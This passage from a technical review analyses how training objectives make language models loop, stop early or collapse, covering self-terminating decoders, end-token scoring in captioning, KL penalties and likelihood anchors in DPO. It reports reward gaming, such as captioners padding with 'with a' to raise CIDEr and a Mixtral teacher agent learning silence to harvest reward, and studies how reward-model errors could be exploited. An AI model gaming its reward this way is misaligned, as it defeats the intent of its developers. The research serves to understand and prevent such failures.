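Recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if it repeated any 30-token string at least 20 times. A looping response may still end, so this is not a measure of non-termination. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger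 model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%.

If the student had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore blame errors in learning, and they show how likelihood training can turn one into a loop. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to an earlier point with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the correct one. The best it can do for likelihood is to give each of the five a probability of 0.14 and keep 0.3 for going back. Greedy decoding then goes back every time. In general, the student repeats itself when

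$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the easy, repetitive step and $n$ is the number of steps that look equally plausible. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a path-finding puzzle with these probabilities and five branches, and the transformers looped at low temperature, meaning with little randomness in sampling.

The same account predicts more loops on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the student's responses remained much longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that randomness gets a model out of loops without correcting what the model failed to learn.

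### Guaranteeing an end

Welleck and colleagues proposed two remedies, neither of which involves a task loss. One is the modified sampler in the table above, which adds the end token to the candidates at every step. Rescaling the probabilities over a smaller set of tokens can only raise the end token's probability, so it stays above $\xi$ and the earlier bound applies. Welleck and colleagues attribute the few remaining long outputs to the finite limit. This remedy does not help greedy decoding, which takes the top-ranked token whatever the other candidates are. A sampled text can also loop for a long time before it ends.

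Their other remedy changes the model's final layer so that the probability of ending rises by construction. At each step $i$, the network computes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of ending at step $t$ is

$$p_t(\text{end}) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t \prod_{i=1}^{t} s_i$$

with a small constant $\varepsilon$. Each step multiplies the subtracted term by a number below one, so the probability of ending goes up every time. Once it passes one half, no other token can outrank it, and greedy decoding has to stop. This happens after about $0.69/\varepsilon$ tokens at the latest. The results for the simple network on Wikitext-2 show the trade-off:

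| $\varepsilon$ | Latest possible greedy ending, in tokens | Greedy non-termination | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.00% | 229.1 |
| 0.001 | 690 | 0.00% | 191.6 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 | 0.02% | 188.4 |
| Ordinary softmax | None | 12.35% | 186.4 |

With the largest $\varepsilon$, the model has to end so early that it predicts human text much worse. With the smallest, the guarantee that outputs end takes effect only after the 1,500-token limit, and a few outputs still reach that limit. On GPT-2, the change made every greedy output end within 500 tokens but raised perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3.

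### Letting the probability of ending fall again

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, suspected that the steady rise caused the higher perplexity. Their example dataset has two texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." After "boy", the model should assign a probability of about one half to ending the text. If a comma follows, that probability should drop sharply, because sentences don't end on a comma. A probability that can only rise has to stay above one half for the rest of the longer text, which at least halves the probability of every later word.

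They replaced the product over all past steps with the current step's value alone:

$$p_t(\text{end}) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t\, s_t$$

The probability of ending can now go up after a full stop and down again when a new sentence begins. It can't go below $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which slowly rises towards one, so greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling must all end eventually.

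Choi and colleagues tested this on small recurrent networks and on GPT-2. The recurrent networks have no fixed context limit, so their outputs could run to around 100,000 tokens. Non-termination fell to zero with either self-terminating design, while some outputs apparently never ended with an ordinary softmax. The new design also avoided the increase in perplexity. At the best setting, the LSTM's perplexity was 101.5 with the new design, compared with 101.6 for the ordinary softmax and 104.5 for the design with the steady rise.

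The results for GPT-2, averaged over ten runs with a limit of 1,000 tokens, are less impressive:

| Final layer | $\varepsilon$ | Perplexity | Greedy non-termination | Floor passes one half after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | – | 20.72 | 27% | Never |
| Non-monotonic | 0.00001 | 20.69 | 23% | 69,000 tokens |
| Non-monotonic | 0.00005 | 20.76 | 24% | 14,000 tokens |
| Non-monotonic | 0.0001 | 20.86 | 22% | 6,900 tokens |
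| Non-monotonic | 0.0005 | 21.63 | 7% | 1,400 tokens |

The standard deviations in the first four rows are 8 to 10 points, so the drop from 27% to 22–24% could be chance. The effect is so small because GPT-2 can handle only 1,024 tokens, and the last column, calculated from the formula, shows that the floor passes one half after that point at every setting. The guarantee is mathematically correct but never takes effect within the model's context. Only the largest $\varepsilon$ clearly reduced non-termination, and it raised perplexity by about 0.9.

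The older design did worse than no remedy when $\varepsilon$ was small. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.00001, 73% of its outputs reached the limit, compared with 25% for the ordinary softmax and 21% for the non-monotonic version. Its outputs probably ran long because its probability of ending can never fall, so the model has to keep that probability low at every full stop in the middle of a text. Top-k sampling with $k=2$ ended every output from all three models, so changing the decoding algorithm worked better here than changing the network.

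### When a task loss helps a model stop

Welleck and colleagues suggested that training on whole generated texts might also solve the problem, because likelihood training never runs a decoding algorithm. The later GPT-2 experiment by Welleck and Cho gives this some support, since nearly all greedy outputs ended after policy gradient training on edit distance.

A loss can make outputs end if it scores the complete output and penalises unnecessary length, as edit distance does. The LM loss penalises all length, so the outputs ended but contained almost no text.

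Policy gradient training improves termination under greedy decoding somewhat indirectly. It uses sampled outputs, and a likelihood-trained GPT-2 ends nearly all of those, so there is rarely an endless text to penalise. Some samples do run longer than they should, and making these less probable raises the probability of ending where a text could reasonably stop. Once the end token is the most probable token at one of those places, greedy decoding stops there too.

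### Captions that end in "with a"

Image captioning research shows the effect of leaving the ending out of the loss. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) introduced a version of policy gradient whose baseline is the score of the model's greedy caption, so training makes a sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the one the model would produce in use. The method raised the best CIDEr score on the test server of MSCOCO, a standard captioning dataset, from 104.9 to 114.7. According to *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020), it became the standard way to train captioning models and spread to other tasks, including summarisation and speech recognition.

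CIDEr measures how many short word strings a caption shares with several human captions of the same image, giving rarer strings more weight. An appendix to *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* reports that when the researchers did not count the end token as a word in this score, fragments such as "with a" dominated the gains. Adding "on a" to the end of "a man on a skateboard" can raise its score, because "on a" is likely to match something in at least one human caption. If the end token is counted, many human captions contain "skateboard" followed by the end token but hardly any contain "on a" followed by it, so adding the fragment loses the match on "skateboard" and the end token.

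The appendix also warns that leaving the first end token out of the policy gradient update led to run-on text. This is probably because the decision to stop then gets no credit for a good caption. When a sample continues and scores well, training raises the probability of the next word, which lowers the probability of ending at that point. No update raises the probability of ending when a sample stops at the right place and scores well. Unlike the fragments, which come from a loss that favours a bad ending, the run-on text comes from a mistake in the training method and could occur even with a perfect loss.

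### How much the missing end token inflates scores

The fragments remained common after this warning. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained two self-critical models with publicly available code, and 46.4% and 43.7% of the models' captions ended in phrases such as "with a" or "on a". They then removed these endings and recomputed the scores. The attention model in the table can focus on different parts of the image as it writes.

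| Model | CIDEr after likelihood training | After self-critical training | After removing the fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |

Nearly half of the apparent gain over likelihood training came from the fragments. The rest remained after the fragments were removed, so training on the metric did improve the match with human captions.

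Guo and colleagues prevented the fragments by letting the model sample, during training, only words that completed a three- or four-word string found at least five times in the human captions. This cut the average number of choices per step from more than 9,000 to 56, and the bad endings disappeared. With attention and four-word strings, the model scored 102.0, below the unrestricted model's 105.7 but above the 100.8 that model scored without fragments. Volunteers who compared the two models' captions for 200 images preferred the restricted model 400 times and the unrestricted one 251 times, and judged the captions equally good 349 times.

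Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) tested the end token itself more cleanly in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*. They trained a transformer by likelihood, then continued from that model with two runs of self-critical training, one with the end token in the score and one without. They repeated this for four random seeds.

| Self-critical training | Average CIDEr-D on the test set | Captions ending in a fragment |
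|---|---|---|
| End token counted | 128.9 | – |
| End token left out | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| End token left out, fragments removed afterwards | 127.3 | None |

CIDEr-D is a variant of CIDEr designed to be harder to exploit. Leaving out the end token still raised the score by 2.0 points and spoiled half of the captions. Once Hu and colleagues removed the fragments, the score fell below that of the model trained with the end token. The omission had therefore also made the rest of the captions slightly worse.

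Hu and colleagues checked how many recent captioning systems omitted the end token. Of 25 systems, 12 counted it, 8 left it out, and 5 had no available code. Leaving it out can raise scores enough to change rankings. When they retrained AoANet, a leading system from 2019, without the end token, its test score rose from 127.6 to 131.0, which they point out would have made it comparable to the leading system of the following year. Readers can't easily detect the problem from a few printed examples, because about half of the captions look normal.

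### Scoring an output that has been cut off

Every training run needs a limit on output length. If the program cuts off outputs that reach the limit and scores only what is left, anything after the cut adds nothing to the loss. The table shows edit distance for the reference "the cat sat on the mat", computed on the full output and on its first six words.

| Output | Full output | First six words only |
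|---|---|---|
| "the cat", then ends | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "the cat sat on the mat", then ends | 0 | 0 |
| "the cat sat on the mat", then 494 more words | 82.3 | 0 |
| "the" 500 times | 83.0 | 0.67 |

The full score penalises failing to stop far more than any other error, but the truncated score does not penalise it at all. Stopping early can even lower the truncated score, because an extra word before the cut is penalised no more than a missing one and may match by chance. Training on the truncated score therefore gives the model no incentive to stop, either before the cut or after it.

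Truncation can also make the LM loss lower for endless text than for text that ends, because an output cut off at the length limit has no end token to add to the loss. Suppose a model is in a loop where each further token adds 0.01 nats and ending would add 7. If the limit is 400 tokens away, continuing adds 4 nats in total, which is less than stopping would add. Without the limit, the loop would add more than 7 nats once it passed 700 tokens.

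Truncation might help explain why the MRT run on edit distance made GPT-2 slightly worse at stopping. If training truncated long outputs, as the evaluation may have done, the loss barely penalised that run for failing to stop. But policy gradient used the same loss and learned to stop, so truncation can't be the only cause.

A simple alternative is to give every unfinished output the worst possible score, an option that also arises with the length limits used in training reasoning models. This encourages the model to finish before the limit, but the loss must also penalise surplus text or score the ending itself to encourage stopping at a sensible point.

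## What does a likelihood anchor do, and how strong must it be?

Giving unfinished outputs the worst score fixes only one fault in one loss. A likelihood anchor is more general because it doesn't depend on which outputs score well under the loss. The strength it needs depends mainly on how much better the degenerate output scores than ordinary text, and on how improbable that output was before training.

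### The optimum without an anchor

Let $r(y) = -c(y)$ be the reward for an output $y$, and let $q$ be the model's probability distribution over outputs. Since the expected reward is an average weighted by $q$, it is highest when the model always produces the best-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". They point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would still produce a single text.

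Several outputs can share the highest reward, for instance when every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that a model that always gives the same correct answer then has the same expected reward as one that varies its correct answers, so nothing in the objective preserves the variety.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

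A KL penalty subtracts a cost for moving away from the starting model $p_0$:

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$, measured in nats, and $\beta$ is its price in units of reward. To find the best $q$, define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log p^*(y) - \log p_0(y) + \log Z\big)$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels $p_0$ and leaves

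$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore $q = p^*$, the starting model with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers and describes it as an exponential tilt of the starting model.

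Suppose the empty output is a million times less likely than a good one at the start but has a reward that is higher by 1. After training to the optimum, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p^*(\text{empty})}{p^*(\text{good})} = 10^{-6}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

The empty output overtakes the good one when $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds a million, or equivalently when $\beta$ is below $1/\ln(10^6)$, about 0.072. The last column of the table assumes that these are the only two outputs.

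| $\beta$ | Empty relative to good | Share of empty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.0724 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 turns an occasional fault into near-total collapse, so a researcher who lowers it in large steps could easily miss the range in between.

When there are several good outputs, weakening the anchor can make the empty output the mode long before it makes it common. Suppose a million equally good outputs each start out a million times likelier than the empty one. The empty output then becomes the mode once the anchor strength falls below 0.072, but it makes up more than half of all samples only below 0.036.

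According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from the expected reward, and the KL penalty only opposes it, so the penalty's strength needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues, less accurately, that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse because the optimum gives some probability to every output that the starting model could produce. That is true of $p^*$ at any $\beta$ above zero, but the probability can be very small. In the last row of the table, the good output appears only once in about 500 samples.

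### The threshold under the LM loss

The general threshold is the reward gap divided by the log of the starting ratio:

$$\beta_{\text{crit}} = \frac{r(\text{empty}) - r(\text{good})}{\log p_0(\text{good}) - \log p_0(\text{empty})}$$

Multiplying every reward by ten raises the threshold tenfold, so whether an anchor weight such as 0.1 is strong or weak depends on the scale of the reward.

The LM loss has a very large scale. In Welleck and Cho's experiment the starting model was also the scoring model, so the reward was $\log p_0(y)$. With a KL penalty, the optimum would have been

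$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{\log p_0(y)/\beta} = p_0(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above one exaggerates their differences but keeps their order. If the starting model's most probable output is empty, as exact searches have found for many models, the optimum's most probable output is also empty at every $\beta$. The penalty can only limit how much probability the empty output gets.

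To see how strong the penalty would have to be, suppose that ordinary texts cost 330 nats each, about the cost of an average human continuation, and together have nearly all the starting probability. Suppose also that the empty output has a probability of one in a million, or a cost of 13.8 nats. The reward gap is then 316, and the empty output takes over when $\beta$ falls below 316/13.8, or about 23. This is more than 300 times the threshold for a gap of 1. (Real texts vary in length, so short texts would gain probability first and the change would be more gradual.)

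### What each anchor constrains

A model that always produces the empty output has a KL divergence from the starting model of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{always empty}\,\|\,p_0) = -\log p_0(\text{empty})$$

This is 13.8 nats if the starting probability is one in a million. For the translation model of Shi and colleagues, it would be 9.4 nats. The penalty does not depend on the length of the texts that the model no longer writes.

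Mixing in likelihood training counteracts empty outputs, because the likelihood loss grows without limit as human text becomes less probable. The model therefore can't stop immediately every time, but it can do so almost every time with only a small increase in loss. If a model ends immediately with probability 0.99 and otherwise writes exactly as before, every human text becomes 100 times less probable. This adds 4.6 nats to the loss on each text, all of it on the first token. Averaged over 108 tokens, the increase raises GPT-2's perplexity only from 20.9 to about 21.8.

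The best trade-off for such a model is easy to calculate. Let $w$ be the share of outputs it still writes in full, $\Delta$ the amount by which a full text's task loss exceeds that of an empty one, and $a$ and $b$ the weights on the task loss and the likelihood loss. Apart from a constant, the combined loss is

$$a\,w\,\Delta - b\log w, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad w = \frac{b}{a\,\Delta}$$

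as long as this is no more than one. With equal weights and a gap of 316, the model writes a full text 0.3% of the time. With a gap of 1, equal weights are enough to keep it writing every time. If training averages the likelihood loss over tokens, the anchor is weaker still.

The table compares the unweighted penalties that five kinds of anchor would give a model whose outputs are empty 99% of the time. It again assumes that the empty output starts with a probability of one in a million. The last row refers to training on pairs of better and worse responses.

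| Anchor | What it holds in place | Cost of ending 99% of outputs at once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a likelihood-trained model | Only the starting point | None |
| Mixed-in likelihood updates | The probability of human text | 4.6 nats per human text |
| Human text among MRT's candidates | The probability of human text relative to the other candidates, if it scores better than their average | None under the LM loss, which favours the shorter candidates |
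| KL penalty | The share of outputs that the starting model finds improbable | 13.6 nats per output |
| Likelihood term in preference training | The probability of the better responses | 4.6 nats per better response |

Starting from a likelihood-trained model can be enough to prevent collapse if training stops early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that adding a KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence from the starting model reaches a chosen limit. At the same divergence, the penalty gives a higher training reward but does not improve the true reward it approximates. The starting point gives no protection if training continues until the task loss stops improving, because the model may have collapsed by then.

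A KL penalty and a likelihood loss are also poor substitutes for each other. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL divergence in both directions during reinforcement learning. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$, the divergence used in the penalty. It reduced $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,q)$, which grows when the trained model drops texts that the starting model would have written, much more slowly. *ARMOR* attributes this to the fact that the penalty lets the model drop some kinds of output as long as the remaining ones were probable under the starting model. Its remedy is to add anchor samples that do not come from the model being trained.

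### GPT-2 with likelihood mixed in

Welleck and Cho tested the second anchor in the table. For each batch, they chose at random between a likelihood update and a task-loss update, with a mixing weight of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

Their text and tables are inconsistent about what this weight means. According to the text, a weight of 0.1 means that nine in ten updates are likelihood updates. But the tables label the same runs "+MLE 0.1", and in three of the four groups the results move towards the likelihood-trained baseline as the weight rises. That trend makes sense only if the weight is the share of likelihood updates, so this report reads it that way. At 0.5 both readings give the same share.

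| Training | Likelihood share | LM loss | Edit distance | Non-termination | Repetition | Average length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 146.4 | 0.938 | 0.379 | 0.545 | 239.7 | 20.9 |
| Policy gradient, LM loss | 0.1 | 47.2 | 0.967 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4.0 | 28.6 |
| | 0.3 | 48.2 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 7.3 | 24.5 |
| | 0.5 | 51.4 | 0.955 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 11.1 | 24.4 |
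| MRT, LM loss | 0.1 | 55.3 | 0.946 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 17.9 | 24.1 |
| | 0.3 | 106.6 | 0.911 | 0.065 | 0.218 | 78.3 | 24.0 |
| | 0.5 | 135.5 | 0.924 | 0.236 | 0.444 | 173.9 | 22.5 |
| Policy gradient, edit distance | 0.1 | 96.4 | 0.901 | 0.016 | 0.183 | 47.8 | 25.4 |
| | 0.3 | 101.9 | 0.904 | 0.041 | 0.212 | 66.5 | 24.0 |
| | 0.5 | 109.7 | 0.904 | 0.076 | 0.303 | 90.9 | 24.0 |
| MRT, edit distance | 0.1 | 151.7 | 0.942 | 0.376 | 0.595 | 244.6 | 22.1 |
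| | 0.3 | 125.0 | 0.913 | 0.143 | 0.362 | 131.2 | 23.2 |
| | 0.5 | 145.5 | 0.931 | 0.297 | 0.458 | 199.4 | 22.9 |

Even when half of the updates were likelihood training, policy gradient on the LM loss produced outputs averaging 11.1 tokens, about a tenth of the human length. The anchor improved perplexity far more than length. With a likelihood share of 0.1, perplexity fell from 45.5 without the anchor to 28.6, while average length rose only from 3.8 to 4.0 tokens. This fits the calculation above, in which a model can end nearly every output immediately and still predict human text well.

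MRT on the LM loss recovered more of its length, but the baseline's faults also returned. With a share of 0.5, nearly a quarter of its outputs never ended and 44% of their four-token strings were repeats. The endless outputs inflated its average length to 173.9 tokens, but those that ended averaged only about 73, close to the baseline's 81. No share in the table gives text that is both long enough and free of loops.

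Under edit distance, the anchor removed MRT's very high perplexity, but Welleck and Cho still describe the solutions as degenerate. With an anchor share of 0.1, the model repeated itself more than the baseline, failed to stop about as often and had a slightly worse edit distance. These are largely faults of the likelihood-trained model, and the anchor preserves them along with that model's good predictions. The effect is milder for policy gradient on edit distance, where raising the share from 0.1 to 0.5 increased non-termination from 1.6% to 7.6% and repetition from 0.183 to 0.303.

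Only the MRT runs on edit distance do not move steadily towards the baseline as the likelihood share increases. The run with the smallest share is the closest to it. This could be chance, because each row comes from one seed. When Welleck and Cho repeated the 0.3 setting with five seeds on the test set, non-termination averaged 22.7% with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, and average length was 178 tokens with a standard deviation of 43.

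The falling perplexities are weak evidence of better text, because likelihood updates minimise the logarithm of perplexity. A lower perplexity mostly shows that those updates worked. Length, repetition and termination are better tests because neither kind of update optimises them directly.

Welleck and Cho's choice of likelihood shares for their main results also shows how easily an anchor ends up too weak. They picked the share with the best validation score on the task loss used in training. Under the LM loss, every increase in the likelihood share raises the loss, so this rule selects the weakest anchor. It selected 0.1 for both methods.

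### A likelihood term in preference training

Many chatbots learn from pairs of responses in which a person or a program has judged one better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without sampling new text. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_c)}{p_0(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r)}{p_0(y_r)}\right)$$

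where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, $\beta$ balances the reward against the divergence from the starting model, much as in a KL penalty.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Making the chosen response ten times less probable and the rejected one a hundred times less probable lowers the loss as much as making the chosen one ten times more probable and leaving the rejected one unchanged. As with MRT, the probability taken from both responses goes to texts that the loss does not score.

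To test a remedy, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, 2024) used Llama-2-70B-Chat to sample 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and paired correct solutions with wrong ones. They added a likelihood loss on the correct solution, divided by the solution's length, to the DPO loss. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set after one round.

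| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Likelihood on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO, starting from a model trained by likelihood on the correct solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Plain DPO made the correct solutions less probable, especially when the model had first been trained on them by likelihood. Adding the likelihood term made them more probable. Earlier likelihood training therefore did not remove the need for a likelihood term in the loss during DPO. Training on the correct solutions alone also made the wrong ones more probable. The accuracy gain is better evidence for the anchor than a fall in perplexity would be, because the likelihood term does not measure accuracy. Most of the correct solutions came from the model itself, so the term anchors it more to checked outputs than to human writing.

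Meta added a similar term when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.2 on the likelihood loss for the chosen responses. It says this loss kept the desired format and stopped the chosen responses from becoming less probable.

Llama 3's developers also removed the end token and other formatting tokens from the DPO loss. With those tokens included, they had seen models repeat text at the end of a response or stop abruptly. They hypothesise that this happens because the tokens occur in both responses of a pair, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. In earlier research, removing the end token from the policy gradient update had caused run-on captions. The likelihood training used alongside DPO may have prevented a similar problem in Llama 3 by still teaching the model where responses end. The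 Llama 3 report includes no comparison with and without each change, so the size of their effects is unknown.

The likelihood term is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding it to DPO for reasoning, on the grounds that plain DPO may teach a model to tell good solutions from bad ones without teaching it to write them. Its example settings for TRL, a training library, weight the DPO and likelihood losses equally. KL penalties are used less consistently. Dymetman describes a KL-penalised reward as the objective of GRPO, the dominant method, but notes that some 2025 work dropped the penalty.

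### KL penalties as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into Bayesian inference. In the formula for $p^*$, the starting model acts as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, so the optimum is a Bayesian posterior. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from this posterior, a standard technique called variational inference.

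Korbak and colleagues conclude that KL-penalised training works because it matches a target distribution. Their evidence is that training on reward without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution without using reinforcement learning avoid it and achieve results comparable to those of KL-penalised training.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. If the optimum is empty text, the target itself is wrong. Bayesian inference doesn't prevent this, because evidence that strongly favours empty text will overcome a prior that makes it rare. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why reward has been observed to grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence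 during training.

GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the KL penalty does not necessarily preserve variety. When $\beta$ is small or several outputs have equal rewards, the target distribution tends to concentrate on few outputs, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses, so even a perfect optimiser would reproduce that concentration. They propose changing the rewards to make the target cover all high-reward outputs.

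Dymetman identifies a further problem, which arises when a model can only approximate $p^*$. With correct-or-wrong rewards, $p^*$ approaches the starting model restricted to correct answers as $\beta$ shrinks, which would preserve the relative frequencies of those answers. In his example with three correct and two wrong outputs, one candidate model is correct 93% of the time and varies its answers almost exactly as $p^*$ does. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time. On his numbers, the repetitive model scores higher on the objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. Lowering $\beta$ can therefore gain a little accuracy but lose most of the variety.

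### An agent that learned to say nothing

A KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, which only approximates human text. Suppose people never give an empty answer, and the starting model does so once in 10,000 times but otherwise matches them. The KL divergence from people to the model is then only 0.0001 nats. If training leaves the model unchanged, its divergence from the starting model is zero, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes gives an answer they never give. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that being close to a good imitation does not guarantee being close to the original.

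Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours simple ones. When something happens for the first time, the data don't rule out that people will respond with some simple new behaviour, so the predictor gives that behaviour a meaningful probability, even if people would never do it. The theorem shows that after any such event, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the predictor stays within a limit. That limit depends on how short a program can describe the reward, the event and a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history, but not on how long the policy then runs.

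More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but so gradually that the safe KL limit grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with the open model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent based on it played a teacher, and the unmodified model played a student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but either the reward outweighed it or the agent learned nothing. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

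With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silent turns use few tokens, so more replies fit into the conversation and the agent collects more rewards. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it used most of its budget trying to.

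The agent incurred the likelihood penalty mainly at the beginning. Once the transcript contained a few silent turns, the unmodified model also assigned silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no further penalty. This resembles the self-reinforcement behind repetition loops.

Per-token figures can make a budget look stricter than it is, because a one-time switch uses as many nats in a long conversation as in a short one. A budget of 20 nats, for example, is only 0.08 nats per token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total divergence.

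As a judge, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the unmodified model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, they infer that the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats away from human behaviour.

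The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that training can amplify simple behaviour that a predictive model fails to rule out. It does not show that the best policies are usually simple, which the theorem also requires, and Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian predictor. The evidence comes from three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little.

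*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes a more pessimistic starting model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it, and request human help when too little probability is left. This would keep the trained model from taking actions that people never take. No one knows how to compute such a model efficiently, so the proposal remains untested. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that strange outputs with a low KL penalty might still have strange summaries, which could make them detectable. That idea would also need testing.

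### Rewards with rare, extreme errors

A KL penalty can also fail if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. They ask whether a small KL divergence keeps the usefulness high, which depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

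Moving a small share $\alpha$ of the outputs to a region with starting probability $p$ produces a KL divergence from the starting model of roughly $\alpha\log(\alpha/p)$ nats when $\alpha$ is much larger than $p$. Suppose errors above a million have a starting probability of $10^{-12}$. A model that produces them once in 100,000 outputs raises its average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0002 nats. If the tail were exponential, their starting probability would be $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

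Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some models achieve an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of usefulness, usefulness grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided it has no upper bound.

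They then examined two open reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, both for random strings and for text from a Llama chat model. A search for strings with unusually high scores found little to exploit. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence.

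Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of usefulness, which they think is false in practice. Their alarming theorem shows that bad models with a low KL divergence exist, but they acknowledge that training might not find them. They also note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart entirely.

A bounded reward does not prevent empty outputs, however. The rewards based on edit distance, BLEU and the LM loss all have an upper limit, as did the reward for each student reply in the Mixtral experiment. Catastrophic Goodhart requires enormous rewards on a tiny share of outputs, whereas collapse to empty text needs only a modest advantage on every output, provided it exceeds the anchor's penalty for stopping, which is $\beta$ times a few nats.

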